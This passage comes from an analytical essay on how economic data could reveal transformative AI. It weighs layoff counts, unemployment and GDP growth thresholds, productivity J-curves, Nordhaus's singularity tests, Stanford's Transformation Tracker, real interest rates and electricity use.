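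A few large companies can also dominate the figures. Block alone announced more than 4,000 cuts in February as part of an AI-driven restructuring, while all employers attributed 3,462 cuts to AI in August. Announced cuts may not happen, and the count doesn't subtract the people those firms hire. Even if the count is accurate, 116,175 cuts in eight months is about 14,500 a month, less than 1% of the layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month in the United States.

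Most importantly, the count of layoff announcements leaves out people whom firms never hired. If the payroll study is right that firms are adjusting by hiring more slowly, the count would miss nearly all of the adjustment.

### Gaps in the official data

The Current Population Survey is timely and records people's occupations, but its response rate fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to around 70% by the mid-2020s. This makes estimates for small groups noisier and may bias them if the people who don't answer have different experiences of work. New graduates who have never had a job also have no occupation to report, so researchers can't tell whether they were hoping to enter an occupation exposed to AI.

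The task lists behind most exposure scores change slowly too. O*NET updates occupations in batches, so a job description can be several years old. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. The data for an occupation may therefore look the same even after AI has completely changed it.

Administrative records avoid non-response but are incomplete in other ways. The Census Bureau's records on hiring cover most employers and include workers' ages and industries, but not their occupations. ADP's records include occupations, but they cover only its clients, and researchers can't link them to each firm's AI use because the firms are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal source as frequent records of all employment that include age and occupation. Governments could collect much of this information by adding job titles to the wage reports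 that employers already file for unemployment insurance.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor each quarter how many workers they had laid off and how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. Including unfilled positions would address a serious weakness of layoff counts, which miss jobs that disappear when firms don't fill them. But employers would still have to decide what caused each change, and they would have incentives to exaggerate or conceal AI's role. If firms instead reported their hiring by occupation and, separately, which AI systems they use, researchers could judge the cause.

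### Unemployment as a threshold

There is no accepted unemployment threshold for transformative AI, but some forecasts and scenarios could serve as one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The lower end of that range would be a poor threshold by itself, because causes other than AI raised American unemployment to nearly 11% in 1982, 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020.

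Massenkoff and McCrory describe two other possibilities. In a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers would double from 3% to 6%. This would add about 0.75 percentage points to the national rate, less than the rise from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in March 2026. In the other scenario, everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce would lose their job. National unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, well above its peak in the Great Recession but below its peak in the pandemic.

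The gap in unemployment between workers who are more and less exposed to AI is more informative than the national unemployment rate. Recessions often hit construction and manufacturing hard, and the pandemic raised unemployment much more among less exposed workers. A three-percentage-point rise in unemployment among exposed workers relative to less exposed workers would therefore be unusual in an ordinary recession, and Massenkoff and McCrory's method should detect it.

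The unemployment rate also excludes people who give up looking for work. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls when they do so, but it also falls as the population ages. It dropped from about 67% in 2000 to below 63% in 2015, largely because of ageing. Limiting the rate to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of this effect.

Another way to exclude recessions is to count a rise in unemployment only if it happens while the economy is growing. Unemployment did rise during the "jobless recoveries" of the early 1990s and early 2000s, but only by about one percentage point after output began to recover. A rise of three points or more during steady growth would be much harder to explain without a change in how the economy uses labour. This threshold would still miss a transformation in which displaced people kept finding other work, as most former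 farm workers did.

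## Economic growth and productivity

Economic growth is probably the most cited indicator of what AI has changed, as opposed to what it can do. Governments already publish GDP every quarter, and historians have estimated it for earlier centuries. GDP covers every industry, so nobody has to guess in advance which ones AI will affect. In an essay for EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, led to faster productivity growth. William Nordhaus used faster productivity growth as one of several tests for an approaching economic singularity.

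### Proposed thresholds

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known proposal in early 2025. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. He reasoned that if intelligence becomes cheap and abundant, the industries that buy it should benefit most, and their higher productivity would raise economic growth.

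Nadella's threshold is too imprecise to serve as a clear test. GeekWire (2025) reported that at a later event he applied the 10% to the developed world, which normally grows more slowly than the world as a whole. He also mentioned 7% to Patel, and 5% for the developed world after inflation. He described rich countries as growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation.

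Benjamin Mann, who proposed the economic Turing test, also treats world economic growth of about 10% a year as a sign that AI has become transformative.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy set a much higher threshold in his 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. His argument relies on a feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do everything workers and researchers do, companies could turn output into more labor by building computers and robots, which would restart the loop. Davidson thought this plausible before 2100, though far from certain. Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have used the same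 30% threshold.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

The thresholds are easier to compare as doubling times. If output grows at a rate $g$ each year, it doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years.

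| Annual growth | Whose figure | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Typical of rich countries | 35 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 5% | Nadella, for the developed world after inflation | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 10% | Nadella, Mann | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | Davidson | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

### Testing the thresholds on history

British growth during the Industrial Revolution was far below the 10% that Nadella suggested "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution". The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated in 1992 that output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.4% between 1780 and 1801, and 1.9% between 1801 and 1831. At 1.9%, output takes 37 years to double. Output per person rose by only about 0.5% a year after 1801 because the population was also growing fast. The older estimates that Crafts and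 Harley revised downwards reached only about 3%.

A growth threshold of 10%, or even 5%, would have missed the event on which the definition of transformative AI is modelled.

Individual countries have also passed these thresholds for other reasons. Japan in the 1960s and China for much of the three decades to 2010 grew at around 10% a year, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. American output grew by more than 15% a year in the early 1940s as factories turned to war production. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. Guyana's rose by more than 60% in 2022 because of offshore oil. A threshold should therefore apply to the world or to a large group of countries. World output has not grown by as much as 7% in any year since 1960.

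One reply to the British figures is that the change in trend mattered more than the rate in any year. Output had grown by about 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1760, so the rate nearly tripled, and it never returned to its old level. By 1831 output was about 2.7 times its 1760 level, compared with 1.6 times if it had kept growing at 0.7%. The same proportional change today would raise annual American growth from its recent average of about 2.4% to 6.6%.

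I think this reply is right about the Industrial Revolution, but it makes for a slow indicator. In a typical year, American growth differs from its average by about two percentage points. Distinguishing a one-point rise in the trend from chance would take about 15 years of data. A four-point rise would stand out after a single year, but a recovery from a recession can also produce a year like that. So a threshold based on the trend would need several years of high growth in a row.

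Definitions that require speed provide a better argument for the high thresholds. To fit Britain's 2.7-fold increase into twenty years, output would have to grow by 5% a year, and to fit it into ten years, by just over 10%. Nadella's figures are therefore about right for an industrial revolution that takes a decade or two, although he didn't derive them this way. At 30% a year, the same increase would take less than four years. (Ending the comparison later than 1831 would raise all these rates.)

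### Bottleneck tasks

AI can become very capable at many tasks without raising output much if production also depends on tasks it can't do. Suppose an engineering firm spends half its working hours on calculations and drawings and the other half on site visits and client meetings, and every project needs both. If AI makes the calculations and drawings ten times as fast and staff use the time saved to take on more projects, the firm can complete about 1.8 times as many. Even if AI makes them instant, the firm can complete only twice as many.

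In general, if AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor $k$, and the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, output per hour is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of labour tasks. Even if those tasks took no human time, output would rise by at most 43% under this formula. Spread over ten years, that adds 3.6 percentage points a year to growth, and the boost then ends unless AI takes over more work.

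The formula also gives the share of working time AI would have to free to reach a given growth rate. For output to grow by 10% a year for a decade, with 2% a year coming from other sources, AI would have to free 53% of working time within the decade. This happens to be close to the share of wages in Karnofsky's condition. The calculation assumes that workers spend all the freed time on the remaining tasks and have enough equipment to do so.

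Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, the formula would give a 30% increase in releases when coding takes up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. The 36% figure is only illustrative, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity doesn't always mean faster work. Downloads matter too, because software that nobody uses adds little to the economy.

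Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) built a growth model around such bottlenecks, which they call weak links. Tasks in their model are complements, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Growth accelerates as machines take over both production and research, but it does so slowly because people still do some of the essential tasks and improve much more slowly than machines. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060.

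The main weakness of the bottleneck argument is that it depends on AI remaining unable to do some essential tasks. If AI does its work instantly, the formula gives a tenfold increase in output when AI does 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold increase when it does 99%. At 100%, the case Davidson had in mind, the formula puts no limit on output. Growth could therefore stay ordinary for years while AI takes over most work, then rise sharply as AI takes over the last tasks. Firms may also find ways around a bottleneck. For example, the engineering firm could replace some site visits with drones, or its clients could decide they need fewer meetings.

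How soon the bottlenecks disappear probably depends on physical work. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by the economist Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all the research work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. In the simple formula, those gains correspond to physical work taking up about 7% of research time in the first two fields and 25–33% in the other two.

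### Delayed returns

Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a remark that Fortune and several economists have applied to AI. American productivity growth did not speed up until the mid-1990s.

The productivity J-curve is one explanation for such delays. Statistics understate productivity growth while firms reorganise around a new technology, then overstate it once the new methods are in use. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes $10 million of goods a year, and for two years it assigns five of them to reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million a year, but the hours of all 100 still count as labour, so measured productivity drops by 5%. In the third year all 100 return to production with better methods and make $11.5 million of goods. Measured productivity has risen 21% from its low point, although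 the new methods raised productivity by only 15%.

The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who proposed the J-curve, estimated in 2021 that, after adjusting for unmeasured investment related to computers and software, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

More detailed data on what firms spend on training and redesign would help distinguish a J-curve from wasted spending, because under a J-curve the firms that spent the most should later gain the most.

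### Benefits that GDP omits

GDP counts what people pay for, so it largely misses the value of free services. If someone stops paying $200 for help with a tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP may fall even though they are better off. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that falling prices can also distort measured output when statisticians infer the output of services from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do twice as much work at half the price, its revenue doesn't change, and statisticians will record the doubling only if their price index captures the price drop.

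In 2019, Brynjolfsson and co-authors proposed GDP-B, a measure to supplement GDP (the B stands for benefits). They asked people how much money they would need to give up a service for a month, and sometimes held them to their choice. They estimated that counting Facebook this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis applied the method to generative AI and estimated that American users would have to be paid an average of $98 to give it up for a month. With 82 million regular users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. That is a lot for a new and mostly free product, but adding it to GDP would leave growth far below 10%. The estimates are rough because people may not know what a service is worth to them, and its value depends on what else they could use. Someone might accept very little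 to give up ChatGPT while Claude is available, but want much more to give up every AI system.

### American productivity in 2026

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This improvement only brings productivity growth back to roughly its long-run average of 2%.

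The improvement also began too early for generative AI to explain most of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect large and lasting effects eventually.

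Evidence from individual industries is slightly more encouraging. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the overall economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries using more AI tended to have faster productivity growth. But a few industries accounted for most of the national pickup in productivity growth since late 2022, and AI adoption explained little of it.

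Soto and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve, sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. They would treat a widening gap between the groups as possible early evidence that AI is affecting productivity. The existing gap alone isn't evidence, because productivity in the most exposed industries might have grown faster than in the others even without AI.

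Some economists are more optimistic. Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase", as reported in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%. That estimate used a figure of 3.7% for GDP growth in the fourth quarter, but the official estimate published on 20 February was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, an article from The Economist, put productivity growth for the year at about 1.9%. The economist Alex Imas had also seen no effect in the aggregate data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

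Other factors were also raising measured productivity. The Mint article notes that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction, which raises the average productivity of the remaining workforce. Investment in data centres was also adding to GDP. Research from the San Francisco Fed found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of this investment.

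If workers had turned every hour AI saved them into extra output, the rise in time savings since late 2024 in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The true effect is probably smaller, as the Korean survey suggests. Half a point a year would matter a great deal over twenty years, but it is hard to see in quarterly data because revisions can be larger than that. The statistics bureau raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1% in a single revision.

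In a survey reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives noticed a similar gap in their own firms. They said AI had improved productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. That could explain part of the gap, since improvements in quality are hard to measure.

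### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants first gave forecasts that reflected everything they believed about AI and the economy. They then gave forecasts for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people:

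- In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs and help run laboratories, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

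On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

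The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging the effects of advanced AI, because the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, and most of the growth in the forecasts would happen before then. For 2045–49, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid, which would double output in 20 years instead of 28. In that scenario, the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 than in their main forecast. They also expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 2.5% a year in 2045–49 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.5% in their main forecast and about 1% recently.

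These would be large changes, but they have precedents. American growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The median economist gave growth in 2045–49 an 80% chance of falling between 1% and 7% if AI progress is rapid. So most of these economists think that AI could surpass people at most tasks and still leave growth below 10% two decades later. If they are right, a 10% growth threshold would miss a radical change in what machines can do.

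Economists most often cited the slow and uneven spread of earlier technologies to explain their forecasts. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is a sensible starting point, but a forecaster in 1760 could have used the same argument against growth of 1.9%. The argument is also weaker in the rapid scenario, because no earlier technology could do most of what people do. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles.

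The survey has weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and the final sample included just two of the well-known economists the organisers had targeted. The organisers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for bias if people with particular views on AI were more likely to accept the invitation.

The survey by Karger and colleagues found that long-run forecasts differed mostly because forecasters disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better benchmark scores alone are therefore unlikely to bring these forecasters together. Evidence about bottlenecks, such as whether software releases start to catch up with the increase in coding, might do more.

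## Capital's share of income, interest rates, investment and energy

While a few bottleneck tasks hold back growth, there might already be signs elsewhere in the economy that machines are replacing labour. Owners of machines would receive a larger share of national income, and firms would spend more of their investment budgets on computers and software. Interest rates might rise, and AI would use a lot of electricity. William Nordhaus proposed tests for some of these changes years before ChatGPT, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks a revised list.

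### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) examines whether better computers and AI will eventually make economic growth accelerate without limit. (A 2021 journal version reaches the same conclusion.) For practical purposes, he dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year.

His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with computers and software. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, firms shift towards the input that is improving fastest. Capital then earns a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because the economy can use its extra output to make more information capital.

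In the standard version of such a model, with competitive markets,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = c\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $A$ its quality, $L$ the amount of labour, $\sigma$ the elasticity and $c$ a constant. Suppose that capital receives 40% of income and that quality-adjusted capital per worker then doubles. Capital's share rises to 43% if the elasticity is 1.25, stays at 40% if it is 1, and falls to 36% if it is 0.8.

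Even with an elasticity of 1.25, quality-adjusted capital per worker would have to grow almost 8,000-fold to raise capital's share to 80%. At 13% a year, that would take a little over 70 years. Nordhaus's simulation, which uses the same elasticity and capital that improves by 10% a year, has a similar delay before growth takes off. Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the simulation, they are growing by 200% a year by year 80, while labour's share is heading towards zero.

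Nordhaus applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | In Stanford's tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | No |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | Yes |
| Rising capital share | Weakly positive | Yes |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | No |
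| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Weakly positive | Yes |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | No |

For the last test, he looked at industries outside information technology. If computers were improving much faster than official figures showed, industries that used them should have had unexplained jumps in productivity, but he found no broad pattern of such jumps.

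The positive results were also far from the levels in his model. Capital's share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Growth in the simulation passes 20% when capital's share reaches that level. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock. Linear extrapolation is unreliable here because the process is supposed to accelerate and the elasticity itself could rise as AI learned to do more tasks. The dates therefore show little more than that the economy of the mid-2010s was nowhere near the threshold.

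### What the Transformation Tracker measures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of these tests for its Transformation Tracker, a set of twelve series that it updates monthly. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because a transformation could raise or lower it, and the elasticity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and a measure of capital's share along whole supply chains. The tracker does not yet cover unrecorded productivity growth, which is by definition missing from the standard accounts, but the lab plans to add a measure based on GDP-B.

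Capital's share of income should rise because a firm that automates a task pays the owner of a machine instead of a worker. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can be used to estimate roughly how much. If labour receives 60% of income and the pay for every automated task moves to capital, the capital share would rise by about 1 percentage point by 2030 in the modest scenario, 5 in the substantial one and 16 in the extreme one, before allowing for new tasks. Nordhaus's trend alone would add about 1.6 points over the same three and a half years. The capital share could therefore reveal the extreme scenario quickly, but it could not distinguish the modest one from the existing trend.

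Capital's share can also rise without automation. Suppose a firm has sales of $10 million, no outside suppliers and a wage bill of $6 million, so 40% of its income goes to capital. If a shortage lets it raise prices by 25%, capital's share becomes 52% with the same workers doing the same jobs. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, including rent from housing, royalties on minerals and the earnings of the self-employed. He regarded his estimate of the rise as an upper bound.

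The network-adjusted private capital share is a better test of whether production still needs people. It traces a dollar spent on a product through all the suppliers and adds up what goes to capital. For example, a factory with no workers might sell a computer for $1,000, keep $400 and pay $600 to suppliers, who spend half of that on wages. The factory's own capital share would be 100%, but the computer's would be only 70%. A computer with a share of 100% would be made without paid labour at any stage, including the production of its components and of the machines that make them. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest, since a self-sustaining loop could begin in one industry long before it reached the rest.

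Three more series measure information capital: information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment, software as a share of software and research and development (R&D), and information-processing equipment and software together as a share of all private business assets. Firms that replace workers with AI need more chips and software, so these shares should rise. But the equipment share has only just returned to its level in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and that level was not a sign of transformation then. All three shares also depend on prices, so a chip shortage could raise the equipment share without any increase in computing power.

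*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that software's share would keep rising. In its model, physical capital, which includes computers and robots, needs instructions from either people or AI. While AI is only a tool, human work stays essential and labour keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck, so physical capital's share of income rises towards 100%. If the model is right, hardware might become more valuable relative to software during a transformation, and the tracker could wrongly count a fall in software's share as evidence against a transformation.

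### How the tracker grades its readings

The lab first arranges every series so that an increase points towards transformation. It then grades each one in four steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it.
2. It uses that model to simulate many alternative histories and refits the trend to each, which allows for error in the original fit.
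3. It takes the 2010 level of each refitted trend, holds it flat and simulates ordinary variation around that level after 2019.
4. It compares the latest one-year average of the real series with the simulated averages.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against it, and anything else is neutral. The readings on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

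| Grade | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; supply-chain capital share for electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in total energy use |

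Four of the twelve series gave mild readings, two gave strong ones, and none was contradictory. If nothing had changed, and each series had a 15% chance of a mild reading and a 5% chance of a strong one, there would be 1.8 mild readings and 0.6 strong ones on average. If the series were also independent, six or more would be at or above the 80th percentile only about 2% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of a transformation than the comparison suggests, because the series are not independent. Output growth raises labour productivity growth almost automatically, and an increase in the value of software raises two of the information-capital shares. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. If the twelve series were three groups of four, with the series in each group always moving together, the chance of six or more high readings would be about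 10%.

The assumption of a flat trend matters more. For a series that stood at 35% in 2010 and had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year, with random variation of about one point (one standard deviation), the lab's line for strong evidence would be about 36.6%. If the series kept to its trend, it would pass that line around 2016 and reach 39.8% by 2026 without having accelerated. Its chance of a strong reading is close to 100% rather than 5%.

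The lab chose this method deliberately so that a persistent trend counts as evidence, while a series that had been falling counts only once it recovers its earlier level. Capital's share in Nordhaus's simulation climbs for decades before growth takes off, which is an argument for this method. But the lab describes both series with strong readings as continuing their historical upward trends, so they are evidence of a slow shift towards capital that began well before generative AI. If the lab had extended the old trends to 2026, both readings would probably be neutral.

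The supply-chain measures also make the capital share less convincing as a sign of automation. If machines were beginning to produce other machines without labour, the capital share in electronics should be among the first to rise, but it is flat or falling slightly. The lab's overall judgment that there is no decisive evidence of transformation seems fair.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the only series in the tracker that depends mainly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real rates would be high. Rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices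 reflect the available information.)

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push up interest rates. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have less reason to save. In the standard model,

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience, $\delta$ is the annual risk of extinction, $g$ is expected growth in consumption and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 30%, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

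Share prices are harder to interpret. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. Chow and colleagues consider interest rates the better signal because both good and bad outcomes from AI push rates up in this model.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) tests the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher long-term real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries gave similar results. The paper focuses on long-term rates because the relationship can reverse over a few years, as when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy. All this evidence comes from ordinary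 differences in growth, though, and the relationship may not hold for growth of 30% a year.

Low long-term rates also can't show that investors have ruled out transformative AI, only that they don't think it is likely. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, normal growth is 2% a year, and a boom with growth of 30% a year might start after 20 years. If investors were certain of the boom, the annual yield on a 30-year bond would be about 9 percentage points higher. If they thought it 50% likely, the yield would be about 2 points higher, and at 10% only 0.3 points. The effect falls faster than the probability because the bond's price depends mostly on the futures without a boom, where an extra dollar is worth most to investors. Likewise, a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add at most about 0.35 points.

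Economists also disagree about which way rates would move. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the effect could depend on the kind of economic growth, such as whether it brings more of today's goods or entirely new ones. Someone who expects a future treatment for ageing might save to pay for it instead of borrowing.

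Who receives the gains could matter even more. In two models by the economist Caleb Maresca, interest rates move in opposite directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households receive the income from automated labour according to their wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ from one another, and the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

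In such models, interest rates can fall if AI makes shareholders richer while other people, whose savings are in safe bonds, expect to be worse off. A worker who fears losing her salary has reason to save even if the economy is growing fast.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

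The result held up when Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for other economic news, though it was not always statistically significant. In a simple model with one representative investor, it would mean that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. It seems odd that better AI would make investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also consider explanations that don't require this:

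- AI shifts wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds.
- The gains go to rich people, who save a large part of them and so increase demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

Their data can't determine which is right. It is also unclear how much the falls have affected the level of rates. Thirty separate and permanent falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, but the tracker showed that real rates were somewhat elevated in July 2026. The falls may overlap or fade, or other forces, such as government borrowing, may have outweighed them.

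The tracker counts a higher ten-year real rate as evidence of transformation. If good news about AI lowers yields, as it seems to have done so far, this indicator has the same defect that led the lab to drop the ratio of capital to output. A ten-year rate is also too short-term to show much about AI that investors expect in fifteen years, which is why Chow and colleagues looked at bonds with maturities of up to 50 years.

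### Electricity

Energy use should rise during a transformation because computers, robots and the factories that build them need power. The tracker covers the growth of total energy use and of electricity generation across the whole economy, and only electricity shows a slight increase. This is roughly the pattern data centres would produce, since they run on electricity and account for a much smaller share of total energy than of electricity. But electric cars, new factories and hot summers also increase demand for electricity.

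AI's share of electricity use is easier to attribute to AI but harder to measure, because electricity meters don't separate AI from a data centre's other work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and that AI servers used about 1%, not counting cooling. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AI to use 7% by 2030.

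If AI's share of electricity use rose from 1% to 7% in seven years and all other use stayed the same, total use would grow by about 6.5%, or 0.9% a year. American electricity use barely changed between 2007 and 2021, so growth of that size would be noticeable, but not extraordinary by the standards of earlier decades.

Efficiency gains make the share difficult to use as a threshold. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. If efficiency improved as fast as demand grew, AI could do far more work without using more electricity. Electricity use can also rise without much benefit to the economy, because a data centre draws the same power whether its output is valuable or goes unused.

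## Decisions delegated to AI

Measures of work, such as hours of AI use or the share of code that AI writes, don't track how many decisions a company has delegated to AI. A company could give AI most of its work and still make every important decision itself, while another could keep all its staff but let software decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a refund.

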